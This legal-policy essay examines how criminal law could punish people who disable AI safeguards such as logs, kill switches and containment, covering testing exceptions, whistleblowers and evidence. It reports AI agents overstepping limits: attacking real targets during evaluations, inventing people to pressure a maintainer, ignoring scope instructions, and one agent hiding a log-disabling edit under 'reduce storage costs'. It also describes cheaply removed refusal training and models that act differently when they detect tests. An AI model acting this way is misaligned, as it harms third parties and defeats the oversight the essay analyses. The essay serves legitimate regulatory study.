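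A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in decisions about them. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), actual influence counts rather than job title, and the rule can apply to conduct abroad. Under this test, the engineer's offence wouldn't make a British company liable, but her manager's might if he runs a big enough part of the business. Slaughter and May think the head of a division would qualify in some companies, and perhaps a senior project manager.

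Once a senior manager has committed the offence, the company has little room to defend itself. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the company authorised the act or knew about it, as long as the manager was generally authorised to do that type of act, according to Mondaq. Good compliance procedures are no defence. Unlike in the United States, the crime need not have been meant to benefit the company, so the company might be criminally liable even if the manager disabled containment to steal its model.

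Nobody knows how far courts will take this, because by May 2026 prosecutors had not brought a case even under the 2023 version. But section 250 would apply automatically to any AI offence that Parliament created. A British drafter should therefore decide whether to add a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions, or accept that a careful company can be convicted because of one rogue manager.

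### A named person or the person in control

A legislature could avoid the search for the responsible executive by making each developer name one in advance. Britain does this in finance, where banks must give every senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

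The Online Safety Act 2023 applies the same idea in criminal law. Ofcom, the media regulator, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's requests for information. If the company commits an offence, such as giving false answers, the named manager also commits one unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

Section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act covers any director or manager whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the company's offence. Courts have read such wording to mean people with real power. In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Francis Boal, an assistant manager at Foyles, a London bookshop. Inspectors had found breaches of fire safety law while he was in charge during his boss's holiday. But he had no say over company policy, and the court thought that Parliament had not meant to punish underlings.

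Both approaches can pick the wrong person. A developer that must name someone may appoint a "head of safeguards" who has no budget and no power to delay a launch. When a log fails, she takes the blame, and everyone above her can say it was her job. Liability that follows control avoids this in principle, but a decision in a large company often passes through so many meetings that no one person seems to have made it. Prosecutors may then charge the engineer whose name is on the code change instead.

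A statute can impose civil liability on a named person and criminal liability on whoever had actual control. The developer would name a senior person and give her the legal power to stop a launch or a running model. She would pay a civil penalty if she failed to take reasonable steps to keep the safeguards working, but being named would not by itself make her guilty of a crime. If the chief executive overruled her, the chief executive would be the person to charge. She should also have *Park*'s defence, so that she would not be liable if the company gave her the title without the power.

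### Orders and refusals

An employer's order doesn't excuse a crime. The Model Penal Code makes obeying orders a defence only for members of the armed forces who don't know that the order is unlawful. Its defence of duress requires force, or a threat of force, that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't resist. A threat to fire an engineer doesn't qualify, even if her visa depends on her job.

An order can still affect what she knew, for example if her manager falsely says that the regulator has approved the change. But if he says only that he'll take responsibility, he hasn't told her that the change is permitted, and he can't take on her criminal liability in any case.

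If an engineer can be charged for following an order to disable a safeguard, the law should also protect her if she refuses. Existing protection is patchy. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, which may not include an engineer who works on server performance. California's general labour law forbids punishing a worker for refusing to take part in something that would break the law. Read literally, that doesn't protect an engineer who refuses to disable a log because she honestly but wrongly thinks it is on the register.

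US railway law has a better model. A railway may not dismiss or discipline a worker for refusing in good faith to violate a federal safety rule. A worker who wins a complaint can get her job back, with lost pay and up to $250,000 in punitive damages.

An AI statute could copy this and protect an engineer who refuses to disable a control because she honestly and reasonably believes it is a required safeguard. It could also entitle her to see the regulator's written permission before she makes the change. Showing a genuine permission would take a manager a few minutes, but a manager without one would have to forge it or drop the request.

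If the engineer refuses, the manager may escape liability because no safeguard has been disabled. Many states punish someone who asks another person to commit a crime, but the general federal law on solicitation covers only violent crimes. A federal AI statute would need its own clause making it an offence to order someone to disable a required safeguard, whether or not anyone obeys. Otherwise, the manager could keep asking engineers until one agreed.

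### When an AI agent made the change

Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share at leading developers has grown much larger since, and the review can be cursory. Suppose coding agents send one engineer 60 changes a day, averaging 200 lines each. If careful reading takes an hour for every 500 lines, she needs 24 hours a day to read them all. Her employer therefore knows that she will approve some changes without reading them.

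One of those changes sets the log to zero. Nobody told the agent to do that, and it listed the edit on line 140 under "reduce storage costs", so it is unclear who disabled the safeguard.

The agent can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person. As Les Leopold writes in Common Dreams, "You can't prosecute software." The engineer who approved the change did cause the log to stop, since the change wouldn't have taken effect without her approval. But she didn't know what she was approving, so she lacks the mental element unless she suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. The same is true of whoever gave the agent its task. The civil tier still applies, because the company owes the penalty regardless of who or what made the edit.

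Collective knowledge may not fill this gap. The AI agent might have recorded that the setting controlled a legally required log. But the First Circuit attributed to the bank what its *employees* knew, and an agent isn't an employee. A company could argue that no human had opened the file containing that information. This would be true more often as the company gave more work to agents, particularly if another agent reviewed that work.

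A legislature could treat the company as knowing whatever its agents record. That seems too harsh for a criminal law, because agents produce far more text than anyone can read, and some of it is wrong. It would be more useful to require a person to type a registered safeguard's name before an agent can change it, the same confirmation step suggested above for human edits. The engineer would then know what she was approving, even if she had read little of the other 199 lines.

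Restricting which tools and files an agent can touch is a form of containment. If the restriction were a registered safeguard, a manager who knowingly lifted it to save his team time would commit the offence at that moment, and the prosecutor wouldn't need to trace what the agents did afterwards. A company that never built the restriction would owe a civil penalty.

### Models that anyone can download

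Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. Users who are said to strip out the safeguards mostly remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had undone this training in Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

Refusal training, like the request filters that OpenAI left off in its tests, isn't a safeguard in the sense used here. The safeguards that count, such as logs, kill switches and sandboxes, are mostly not in the download because they belong to the computers that run the model. Someone who runs downloaded weights at home without a log hasn't switched anything off, because no log came with them.

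The offence therefore applies to outsiders only if the law gives them a duty of their own. Requiring a hobbyist with one computer to keep records for a regulator would make little sense. But a company that runs a powerful downloaded model for a million customers is in much the same position as the original developer and should have the same duties. If it then knowingly disables its log, its staff can be charged like anyone else's.

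Laws on when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it have tended to depend on how much work went into the change. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one, with duties for whoever tuned it, only if the tuning cost more than $10 million. A $200 alteration falls far below that threshold. A test based on how many people or machines the model serves would fit better. According to Tom's Guide, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish "unaffiliated individuals", which could include someone who modifies a model alone, if the result had the forbidden abilities.

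The original developer should arguably be liable for what strangers do with its model, because it could foresee their alterations, gains reputation if not money from the release, and is usually the only party able to pay for the damage. But it has no control after publication. It can't restore a log on someone else's computer or recall the weights, so in *Park*'s terms it is powerless to correct the violation. A criminal law that held it liable anyway would in practice forbid publishing powerful weights, and a legislature that wants such a ban should pass one openly.

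The developer did have control on the day it published the model. If the law required permission for that release and the developer knowingly released the model without it, the offence of unauthorised deployment already covers the decision, and the prosecutor doesn't have to find out who altered the model later. If the release was lawful, the developer should be criminally liable for an outsider's violation only under the ordinary rules of complicity, for example if its staff helped a customer run the model without the required log, knowing that the customer was bound by the law.

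## Exceptions for testing, repair and emergencies

Some people need to switch off a model's protections to find out how dangerous it is. An evaluator testing whether a model could help a criminal break into a bank learns little if a filter blocks the model's first attempt. She has to turn the filter off, which a law against disabling any safety control would make a crime.

The narrower offence proposed so far would not cover her, because it doesn't count request filters as safeguards. But evaluators also have reasons to disable the safeguards it does count. They have to make a log fail to check that the failure sets off an alarm. Some tests also loosen containment by giving the model internet access, so that it can download the tools a human attacker would use.

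### The AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs with the filters off and the internet connected. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately chose both settings to measure the most the models could do, and such settings had been common practice among evaluators.

Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

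The agents began doing this on 25 July, and AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this test. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

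The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, so they didn't escape. If the law had required containment during tests, the evaluators who opened the connection would have knowingly removed a safeguard, and an offence without exceptions would have applied to them.

Prosecuting them would probably have done the public more harm than good. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a later test, again with the models' safeguards disabled, two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The test would probably have revealed much less with the safeguards on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber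 Security Centre told organisations after the test to revisit their risk assessments.

### The testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a "covered incident" includes only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. If a model sabotages a shutdown command during such a test, the company doesn't have to report it and the government can't issue an emergency order over it.

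The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that this leaves out the events that prompted the bill. That seems right. The sponsors introduced the bill the same week OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in (HotHardware, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, 2026), and that break-in began in a test, as did the incidents at Anthropic and AISI.

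There is still a good case for some exclusion for testing. Evaluators try to make models misbehave, so a successful test often looks like an incident. In a simulation that AISI ran before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the model completed a forbidden attack on the software supply chain in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If each of those attacks counted as a loss of control, 100 runs would produce about 29 reportable incidents, even though no live system was at risk. A developer could avoid these reports, and the risk of an emergency order, by testing less.

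The exclusion could instead cover only events that affected no person or computer outside the test environment. It would then cover the attacks in the simulation but not AISI's July incident or the Hugging Face break-in.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill already defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so a company would struggle to apply that term to an attack on somebody else's servers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company could use that phrase for almost any test with a plan. Congress would have to define or delete the phrase. Even then, the bill might not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because it leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

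The exclusion also doesn't permit anyone to disable anything. A covered company must maintain its shutdown capability at all times, and the bill makes no exception for a company that turns off its main kill switch for an hour to test the backup. A criminal offence would need an exception for this kind of work.

### Conditions for a testing exception

The exception should apply only to a test meant to answer a stated question about the model or its safeguards, and only if the test serves no customers. Otherwise a company could call its launch a test. The engineer in the opening example couldn't use this exception, because she turned off the log to make a product faster.

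The exception should also require written approval beforehand, a substitute control, a time limit, a record, and notice to the regulator. These conditions resemble the voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for training and testing highly capable agents, including those with reduced safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises the agencies' practices.

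The approval should come from a senior person who isn't running the test, and it should name the model, the safeguard and the reason. That would stop an engineer from falsely claiming, once caught, that she was running a test. It would also require a new decision for each new model, which AISI's July test lacked. Getting approval would delay testing, though one approval could cover a whole series, such as all 122 of AISI's runs. Software shouldn't be able to grant approval. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission to attack, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as permission.

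A substitute control replaces the function of a disabled safeguard. If the main log must be off for a test, a separate recorder can run instead. If a model needs files from the internet, engineers can route its traffic through a monitored gateway that reaches only approved addresses, as the US agencies recommend. Simulating the internet is safer still but makes the results less reliable, because a model may behave differently if it detects signs of a simulation.

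Instructions to the model are not an adequate substitute for containment. After AISI rewrote its instructions to GPT-6 Astra to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. In follow-up experiments on Mythos 5, AISI repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model's attack rate did not fall.

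Someone also has to check the substitute before the test starts. AISI built a hardened network with outside help, but a misconfigured router still let the models reach internal services more easily than intended.

The time limit keeps a forgotten temporary change from becoming permanent. Ideally, the software restores the safeguard automatically when the limit expires. But a short limit can ruin a test. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the hardened network took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour limit would have cut off at least half of its runs. The approval should therefore set the limit for each test, with a statutory maximum of perhaps 30 days. A time limit would have helped little in AISI's July incident, where the trouble lasted only three days. That incident required live monitoring, which should be one of the substitute controls.

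The record should show which version of the model ran, with what settings, who approved them and what changed. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains why an evaluator may need these details months later. Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed tests in which models reached real systems, and the evaluation company Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one faulty scenario. Without good records, an evaluator that finds such a fault can't tell which other tests it affected. But detailed records of successful attacks are also useful to attackers, so the developer has to pay for secure storage and restrict who can read them.

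Developers should send the regulator a few lines of notice before the test, and a second notice within a day if anything reaches the outside world. The second notice matters because victims may not know they were affected. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusion until Anthropic told them. Developers shouldn't have to wait for the regulator's permission, because a small agency could hold up urgent safety work for weeks. The drawback is that the regulator would have a list of the industry's most sensitive tests, which it would have to protect.

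The exception should protect people from criminal charges unless the approval or substitute control was missing, or someone knowingly kept the safeguard off after the approved period. Other failures of timing, record-keeping or notice should lead to a civil penalty for the company, because an evaluator shouldn't go to prison when a colleague sends a notice two days late. The exception should also cover independent evaluators, since developers let organisations such as AISI test models with safeguards off.

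### Maintenance

Most repairs need no exception, because the definition of disabling suggested earlier already leaves out short outages and like-for-like replacements.

For long repairs, and for any repair to a kill switch or containment, the simplest rule is to stop the model until the work is finished. A stopped model produces nothing to log and can't escape. The developer loses revenue while the model is stopped, which gives it a reason to build backup safeguards. If the developer can't stop the model because customers depend on it, the developer should meet the conditions for a test.

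Sometimes a safeguard causes the emergency. Suppose a log fills every disk overnight and the service starts to crash. The engineer on call can't wait for a senior manager to sign a form, so the statute could let her switch the log off for up to 12 hours if she tells the regulator by the end of the next working day. She should still have to keep whatever records she can.

### When a shutdown would endanger people

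Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which emergency calls need an ambulance first. Suspicious traffic elsewhere is about to trigger an automatic shutdown, and an engineer blocks the shutdown for 40 minutes while the hospital moves to its backup. She may have saved a patient's life by knowingly disabling a shutdown capability.

The Model Penal Code has a general defence for people who break a law to avoid a greater harm, but federal law may not. In 2001, the US Supreme Court said it was an open question whether federal courts could recognise such a defence without a statute. The AI statute should therefore include this defence. It could protect a person who reasonably believes that a shutdown would put someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, that leaving the model running is less dangerous, and that no milder step would work. In the hospital case, a milder step might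 be to cut off every other customer. The protection should end once the backup is running.

Financial loss shouldn't qualify, because almost every shutdown costs somebody money. If the hospital had no backup because the developer had never planned for a shutdown, the engineer should still have her defence, and the developer should pay a civil penalty.

A government order to shut a model down is harder to deal with. Klaassen and Frazier also find it unclear when using a kill switch is justified, and CyberScoop warns about the effect on power grids, water systems and banks. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and measures such as moving services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But a company that challenges an order must obey it while waiting for a decision, and if the Secretary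 doesn't respond, the challenge is refused. The wait can last up to five days, which is too long for an ambulance service that relies on the model.

Letting each engineer decide whether to obey would defeat the purpose of an emergency order. The order itself should instead allow a short handover, perhaps two hours, for services on a list that the regulator keeps. An engineer who kept the model running for those services during that time would not be defying the order.

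### Privacy law and court orders

Logs often contain personal data, which privacy laws sometimes require a company to delete. EU law limits the conflict between this duty and the duty to keep logs. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but not where the law requires the company to process it. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

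A developer can usually satisfy both logging and privacy duties by deleting a person's name and messages while keeping the time, the command that the agent ran and a note of what was deleted and why. The exception should cover only the deletion that privacy law requires, so it should not protect an engineer who wipes a whole day's log because one customer asked for erasure.

Courts can also override a company's ordinary deletion rules. In May 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. A developer under such an order should keep the logs and ask the court to resolve any conflict with privacy law.

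The reverse case, in which an order requires someone to disable a safeguard, is rarer. Police might get a warrant to seize the server that holds a log, for instance. The person who complies needs a defence, but only for a binding order from a court or agency with authority over the developer. A phone call from an official isn't such an order, and a foreign government's decree shouldn't excuse an engineer in California who removes containment.

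### Outside researchers

A security researcher who finds a way around a developer's containment has bypassed a safeguard, and the developer may well have preferred that nobody look. An exception for her should therefore not require the developer's written approval.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, meaning work done to find or fix a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The definition is sensible to borrow, but researchers need it in the statute, because the department could drop this policy without any change in the law, as it dropped the diesel prosecutions.

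The exception could protect a researcher who works through her own account, stops once she has shown that the flaw exists, leaves every safeguard working for everyone else, and promptly tells the developer and the regulator. She would qualify if she proved that an agent can leave its sandbox by having it send one harmless message to her own server, but not if she sent it into a stranger's network.

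### Who has to prove the exception

An engineer may claim that she turned off the log for an approved test, and the prosecutor may deny that there was a test. American legislatures can generally require the accused to prove such a defence, unless it simply denies an element of the crime. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act similarly requires an employer to prove its claim that it did everything reasonably practicable.

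The usual reason for shifting the burden is that the accused has the evidence. This applies to a company, which keeps the approvals and test records, but often not to an engineer, who may have lost access to her email the day the company dismissed her.

Suppose jurors think there is a 40 percent chance that a manager approved a developer's test. If the developer has to prove the approval on the balance of probabilities, they must convict her despite a large chance that she is innocent. They must acquit her if the prosecutor has to disprove the approval beyond reasonable doubt.

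In a criminal case, the accused should only have to point to some evidence of an exception, such as a message that mentions the test. The prosecutor should then have to disprove the exception. This is also the rule suggested above for replacement safeguards, and it resembles the rule in *Ruan*, the case about doctors who prescribed opioids. In a civil case, the company should have to prove that the exception probably applied, so a company without records would usually lose.

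A few guilty people will escape conviction by producing a vague email about "testing". Requiring companies to notify the regulator of tests limits this, because a prosecutor can then show the jury, for example, that the company reported 14 tests that month but not the one the defendant claims to have run.

### Reporting and fixing a violation

The Kill Switch Act's 30-day cure clause covers only trivial violations and technical defects. It would add almost nothing to a criminal offence like the one proposed here, which already excludes trivial losses by requiring a material impairment and unintended defects by requiring knowledge.

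A broader clause that also forgave deliberate acts would do real damage. Someone who switches off a log on purpose knows about the violation at once, so she would have 30 days to use the faster system before restoring the log. The engineer's three weeks would fall within that period.

Cure periods are more useful in the civil tier, where the aim is to get safeguards working again. But the bill's version has a gap: it requires the company to correct the problem but not to tell anyone about it. Under a 2000 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a civil penalty if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, normally fixes it within 60 and meets several other conditions. An AI regulator could make a similar offer with shorter periods, since a missing log can't be reconstructed later.

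The EPA generally won't recommend criminal charges against a company that meets its conditions, but it reserves the right to recommend them against individual managers and employees. An AI law with the same policy would let a developer protect itself by reporting its own engineer, so the law should also let the engineer protect herself.

A person who disables a safeguard could have a complete defence if she restores it and tells the regulator within 24 hours of disabling it, before she knows of any investigation and before anyone suffers serious harm. Alternatively, a prompt report could count only as a reason for a lighter sentence, much as the Kill Switch Act treats voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. A complete defence would do more to get the safeguard restored, because a person who expects a conviction either way may prefer to stay silent and hope not to be caught.

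Some people would abuse this defence by planning a one-day outage for a launch and reporting it the next morning. To limit that, each person should be able to use the defence only once, and it shouldn't be available to anyone who disabled a log to hide something. The person's employer would still owe the civil penalty if the outage was long enough to trigger it, and the regulator would know from the report which launch to examine.

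## Detecting, proving and prosecuting a violation

By turning off the log for three weeks, the engineer in the opening example prevented the best record of what the model did during that time from being made. But if the offence has no danger element, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the model did, only that the log was off, that this engineer turned it off, and that she knew the law required it to be on. Most of the evidence for those facts is in change records, messages and colleagues' memories.

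The bigger problem is that her employer controls nearly all of this evidence and may not want anyone to look at it. A regulator needs at least one source that the company can't secretly edit.

### Where the evidence is

An investigator would probably start with the change history, which is good evidence that the safeguard was disabled but identifies an account rather than a person. The engineer who owns the account may claim that a coding agent was using her credentials, and sometimes that will be true. The history can also show what she knew, especially if it records that she typed the safeguard's name to confirm the change. Her messages from around that time may be even better evidence of what she knew.

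Engineers can make it detectable if somebody rewrites a change history or a log. A program calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each record together with the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint 2 = hash(record 2 + fingerprint 1)

Altering a log record changes its fingerprint and every later one. If the developer sends its latest fingerprint to an outside body every minute, it can't change older records without creating a mismatch with the fingerprints that body holds. The outside body learns almost nothing about customers, because a fingerprint is typically 64 characters long and doesn't contain the record.

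An engineer can still turn off a fingerprinted log, but if each fingerprint arrives with a running count of records, the outside body will notice within minutes that the count has stopped. To hide the gap, the engineer would have to feed the log dummy records, which would be strong evidence that she knew the log mattered.

Other companies hold evidence too. If a developer billed customers for 20 million requests on a day when its log recorded none, the log was off. Victims may also keep records. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in five days before OpenAI announced that it was responsible, and later published a technical timeline. Such records can show what a model did, but rarely which employee changed a setting or why.

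Auditors can find unreported gaps in logging if they check enough days. Suppose the log was off for 21 days in a year. An auditor who checks ten random days has about a 45 percent chance of picking at least one of those 21, and one who checks 30 days has about an 84 percent chance. Both figures are far above the 12 percent at which breaking the law stopped being profitable in the earlier example. These figures hold only if the developer hasn't invented records to fill the gap.

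Proposals differ on what the auditor must do next. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to report material deviations from a developer's framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft under which outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce about an "imminent enumerated risk". A missing log on a well-behaved model probably wouldn't qualify. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mostly on developers' reports about themselves.

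US securities law has a stricter model. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act that management won't fix must report it to the board. The company then has one business day to tell the regulator, and if it doesn't, the auditor must do so. An AI law could require the same reporting whenever someone disables a registered safeguard, however low the risk seems.

Inspectors can use known requests to test whether a log works today, but not whether it worked last month. The U.S. House bill on kill switches would allow remote monitoring and on-site inspection to verify that a company had carried out an emergency order. It doesn't provide for routine visits, although the Secretary of Homeland Security could demand documents at any time.

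Incident reports can establish when managers learned of a problem, which matters if they then failed to restore the safeguard. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. But SB 53's definition covers events such as a death caused by loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, so an employee who turns off a log hasn't caused a reportable incident. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would come closer to covering that act by requiring developers to report "failures of critical safeguards", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

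### Whistleblowers

A colleague who heard the engineer say "the regulator will never notice" can give direct evidence of the engineer's state of mind, which the other sources mostly lack.

US prosecutions of ships for illegal dumping show how useful insiders can be. Ships must record their handling of oily waste in an Oil Record Book. The tanker P/S Dream dumped contaminated waste on its way to New Orleans in January 2023, and its Oil Record Book omitted the discharge. A crew member alerted the Coast Guard and shared videos, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The captain received eight months in prison, and the case revealed that senior managers had known of his plan. KKC's *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)* describes another case, in which a crew member supplied photos and video of altered engine-room systems and colleagues confirmed his account. KKC is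 a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so it has reason to choose cases where they succeeded.

Crew members have a financial reason to come forward, because a court can give them up to half of the fine. Staff at AI companies have no comparable scheme. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and contractors but would not pay rewards, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending that November.

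The bill would protect people who report a breach of federal AI law or a failure to respond to a specific danger. Until a federal law requires developers to keep the log, an employee who reports that it is missing would have to point to a specific danger, which may be hard to identify. California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, though its protections mainly cover safety staff. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act. Britain's business committee lists weak whistleblower protection as one of the country's ten gaps. Former AI employees told the committee about contracts and financial penalties that discourage people from speaking out, according to SCL.

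A reward might offset some of that financial pressure, but it can also encourage delay. With a fine of $2 million a day and a 10 percent reward, an employee who notices a missing log could gain $200,000 for each day she waits to report it. The law could avoid this by basing the reward only on the days before she noticed.

### Why missing logs are easier to prove

A log runs continuously, so disabling it usually leaves a gap with a start and an end. Investigators can compare the gap with billing records and calculate whether it exceeds the legal threshold. A kill switch does nothing visible until someone uses it, so if an engineer disables it on 3 March and restores it on 24 March, the prosecutor may have to rebuild the system as it was between those dates to show that the switch would have failed. Containment cases can be just as technical, because an engineer may have opened one network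 connection while a second barrier still blocked the model.

A logging offence can also help when prosecutors can't charge anyone for the underlying harm. In 2021, the tanker Clipper Saturn discharged oily water while anchored off Togo. American prosecutors generally can't charge a foreign ship for polluting another country's waters, but they can charge it for bringing a false record book into an American port. The owner paid a $1.5 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Shipping Company Fined $1.5 Million for Oil Record Book Offense*. Similarly, a prosecutor who can't prove that a model attacked a foreign bank might still prove that its developer had turned off the log.

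Knowledge is no easier to prove in a logging case than in a kill-switch or containment case. Logs often fail by accident, and a jury may regard a missing log as a paperwork problem. A separate logging offence should therefore have the same mental element as the other two offences, even if its maximum sentence is lower.

### Destroyed records and records never made

Federal law already punishes people who destroy evidence. Congress passed 18 U.S.C. 1519 in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, and it carries up to 20 years in prison. The Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model instruction for juries, lists two elements:

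- The accused knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record, document or tangible object.
- The accused intended to impede, obstruct or influence an actual or contemplated investigation of a federal matter.

A person can commit this offense before any investigation begins, and obstruction need only be a substantial motive, not the main one. An engineer who deletes last month's log after hearing that her model has broken into a hospital's network could easily be guilty. An engineer who turned off logging for speed wouldn't be, because she wasn't trying to obstruct anyone.

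It is harder to prosecute someone who turns off a log so that investigators will find nothing. She has the intent that section 1519 requires, but it is hard to identify a record she destroyed. In *United States v. Katakis* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld an acquittal because prosecutors hadn't proved that a man who meant to delete emails had succeeded. The court also held that moving them to a "deleted items" folder didn't count as concealing them. If a failed deletion isn't enough, preventing a record from existing probably isn't either. A prosecutor could answer that section 1519 also prohibits covering up records and making false entries, and that a log that silently skips commands is false as a whole. Prosecutors have made a similar argument about ships' record books that omit discharges. The argument works better for a log that records 40 percent of commands than for one that is off,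 and courts don't seem to have settled either case.

The Supreme Court narrowed the section further in *Yates v. United States* (2015). John Yates, a fisherman, had undersized fish thrown overboard after an inspector found them. Five justices held that the fish weren't "tangible objects", and four of those five limited the term to objects that people use to record or preserve information. A server full of logs meets that test, but a kill switch probably doesn't. Justice Kagan dissented and would have included any physical object. She thought dumping the fish was as blameworthy as shredding the catch log.

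Developers can also cite the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) in their defense. In October 2001, as an investigation loomed, managers at Andersen, Enron's auditor, reminded staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, and staff then shredded documents on a large scale. A jury convicted the firm under an older law against corruptly persuading others to withhold or destroy evidence. The Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen sincerely believed its conduct was lawful. The Court required consciousness of wrongdoing and a link to a particular proceeding that the accused had in mind. It added that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid retention policy, even one meant partly to keep information from the government.

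Section 1519 doesn't require a link to a particular proceeding. But a developer whose policy deletes logs after seven days could still say it was only following that policy. A statute can rule out this excuse by setting a minimum retention period, such as the EU's six months. The new offence should cover turning off the log, and section 1519 can still apply to people who destroy the evidence afterwards.

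### Compulsory reports and the right to silence

A developer that must report a missing log has to ask its engineers what happened, and the engineer who turned off logging may refuse to answer. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing a person to give evidence against herself in a criminal case.

An AI developer can invoke the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, but the company that employs her can't. The Supreme Court has treated the privilege as personal since 1906, partly because the state creates companies and may check whether they obey the law. Also, most evidence of corporate crime is in the company's own files, so prosecutors could rarely prove a case if the company could withhold them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court made even the sole shareholder of two companies hand over their records. Prosecutors couldn't tell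 the jury that he personally had produced them, but they could use the contents.

The law can compel a company to report a disabled safeguard, but compelling the engineer who disabled it is riskier because it may violate the privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed states to make drivers stop and give their names after an accident, because most accidents involve no crime. It wouldn't let the government punish gamblers for failing to register, however, because registering amounted to a confession. A duty on "anyone who knowingly disables a safeguard" to report it looks more like the gamblers' case.

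Even a company that wants to report honestly depends on what its staff tell it. It can usually threaten to fire an engineer who won't talk to its lawyers, because the Fifth Amendment restrains the government, not private employers acting on their own. The company normally decides whether that interview stays confidential, and it can give her answers to prosecutors in return for lighter treatment. An engineer who knows this has good reason to say as little as possible, so the company's report may list the cause as "unknown".

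Limited-use immunity would make it safer for a witness to explain what happened. Prosecutors couldn't use her statements against her, or evidence those statements led them to, but they could use evidence from an independent source. The US Supreme Court held in 1972 that this protection is enough to let the government compel testimony. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act has a narrower rule. Inspectors can require a person to answer questions, but a court can't admit the answers against that person.

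Granting a suspect immunity for their testimony can ruin a later prosecution if investigators are careless. In 1990, an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because his televised, immunised testimony to Congress might have influenced trial witnesses. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by copying the change history before interviewing anyone and keeping prosecutors away from the interviews. A guilty engineer would then gain little by confessing early, because the regulator would already have preserved the independent evidence against her. The immunity shouldn't cover false statements or extend to the company.

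### Who investigates and who prosecutes

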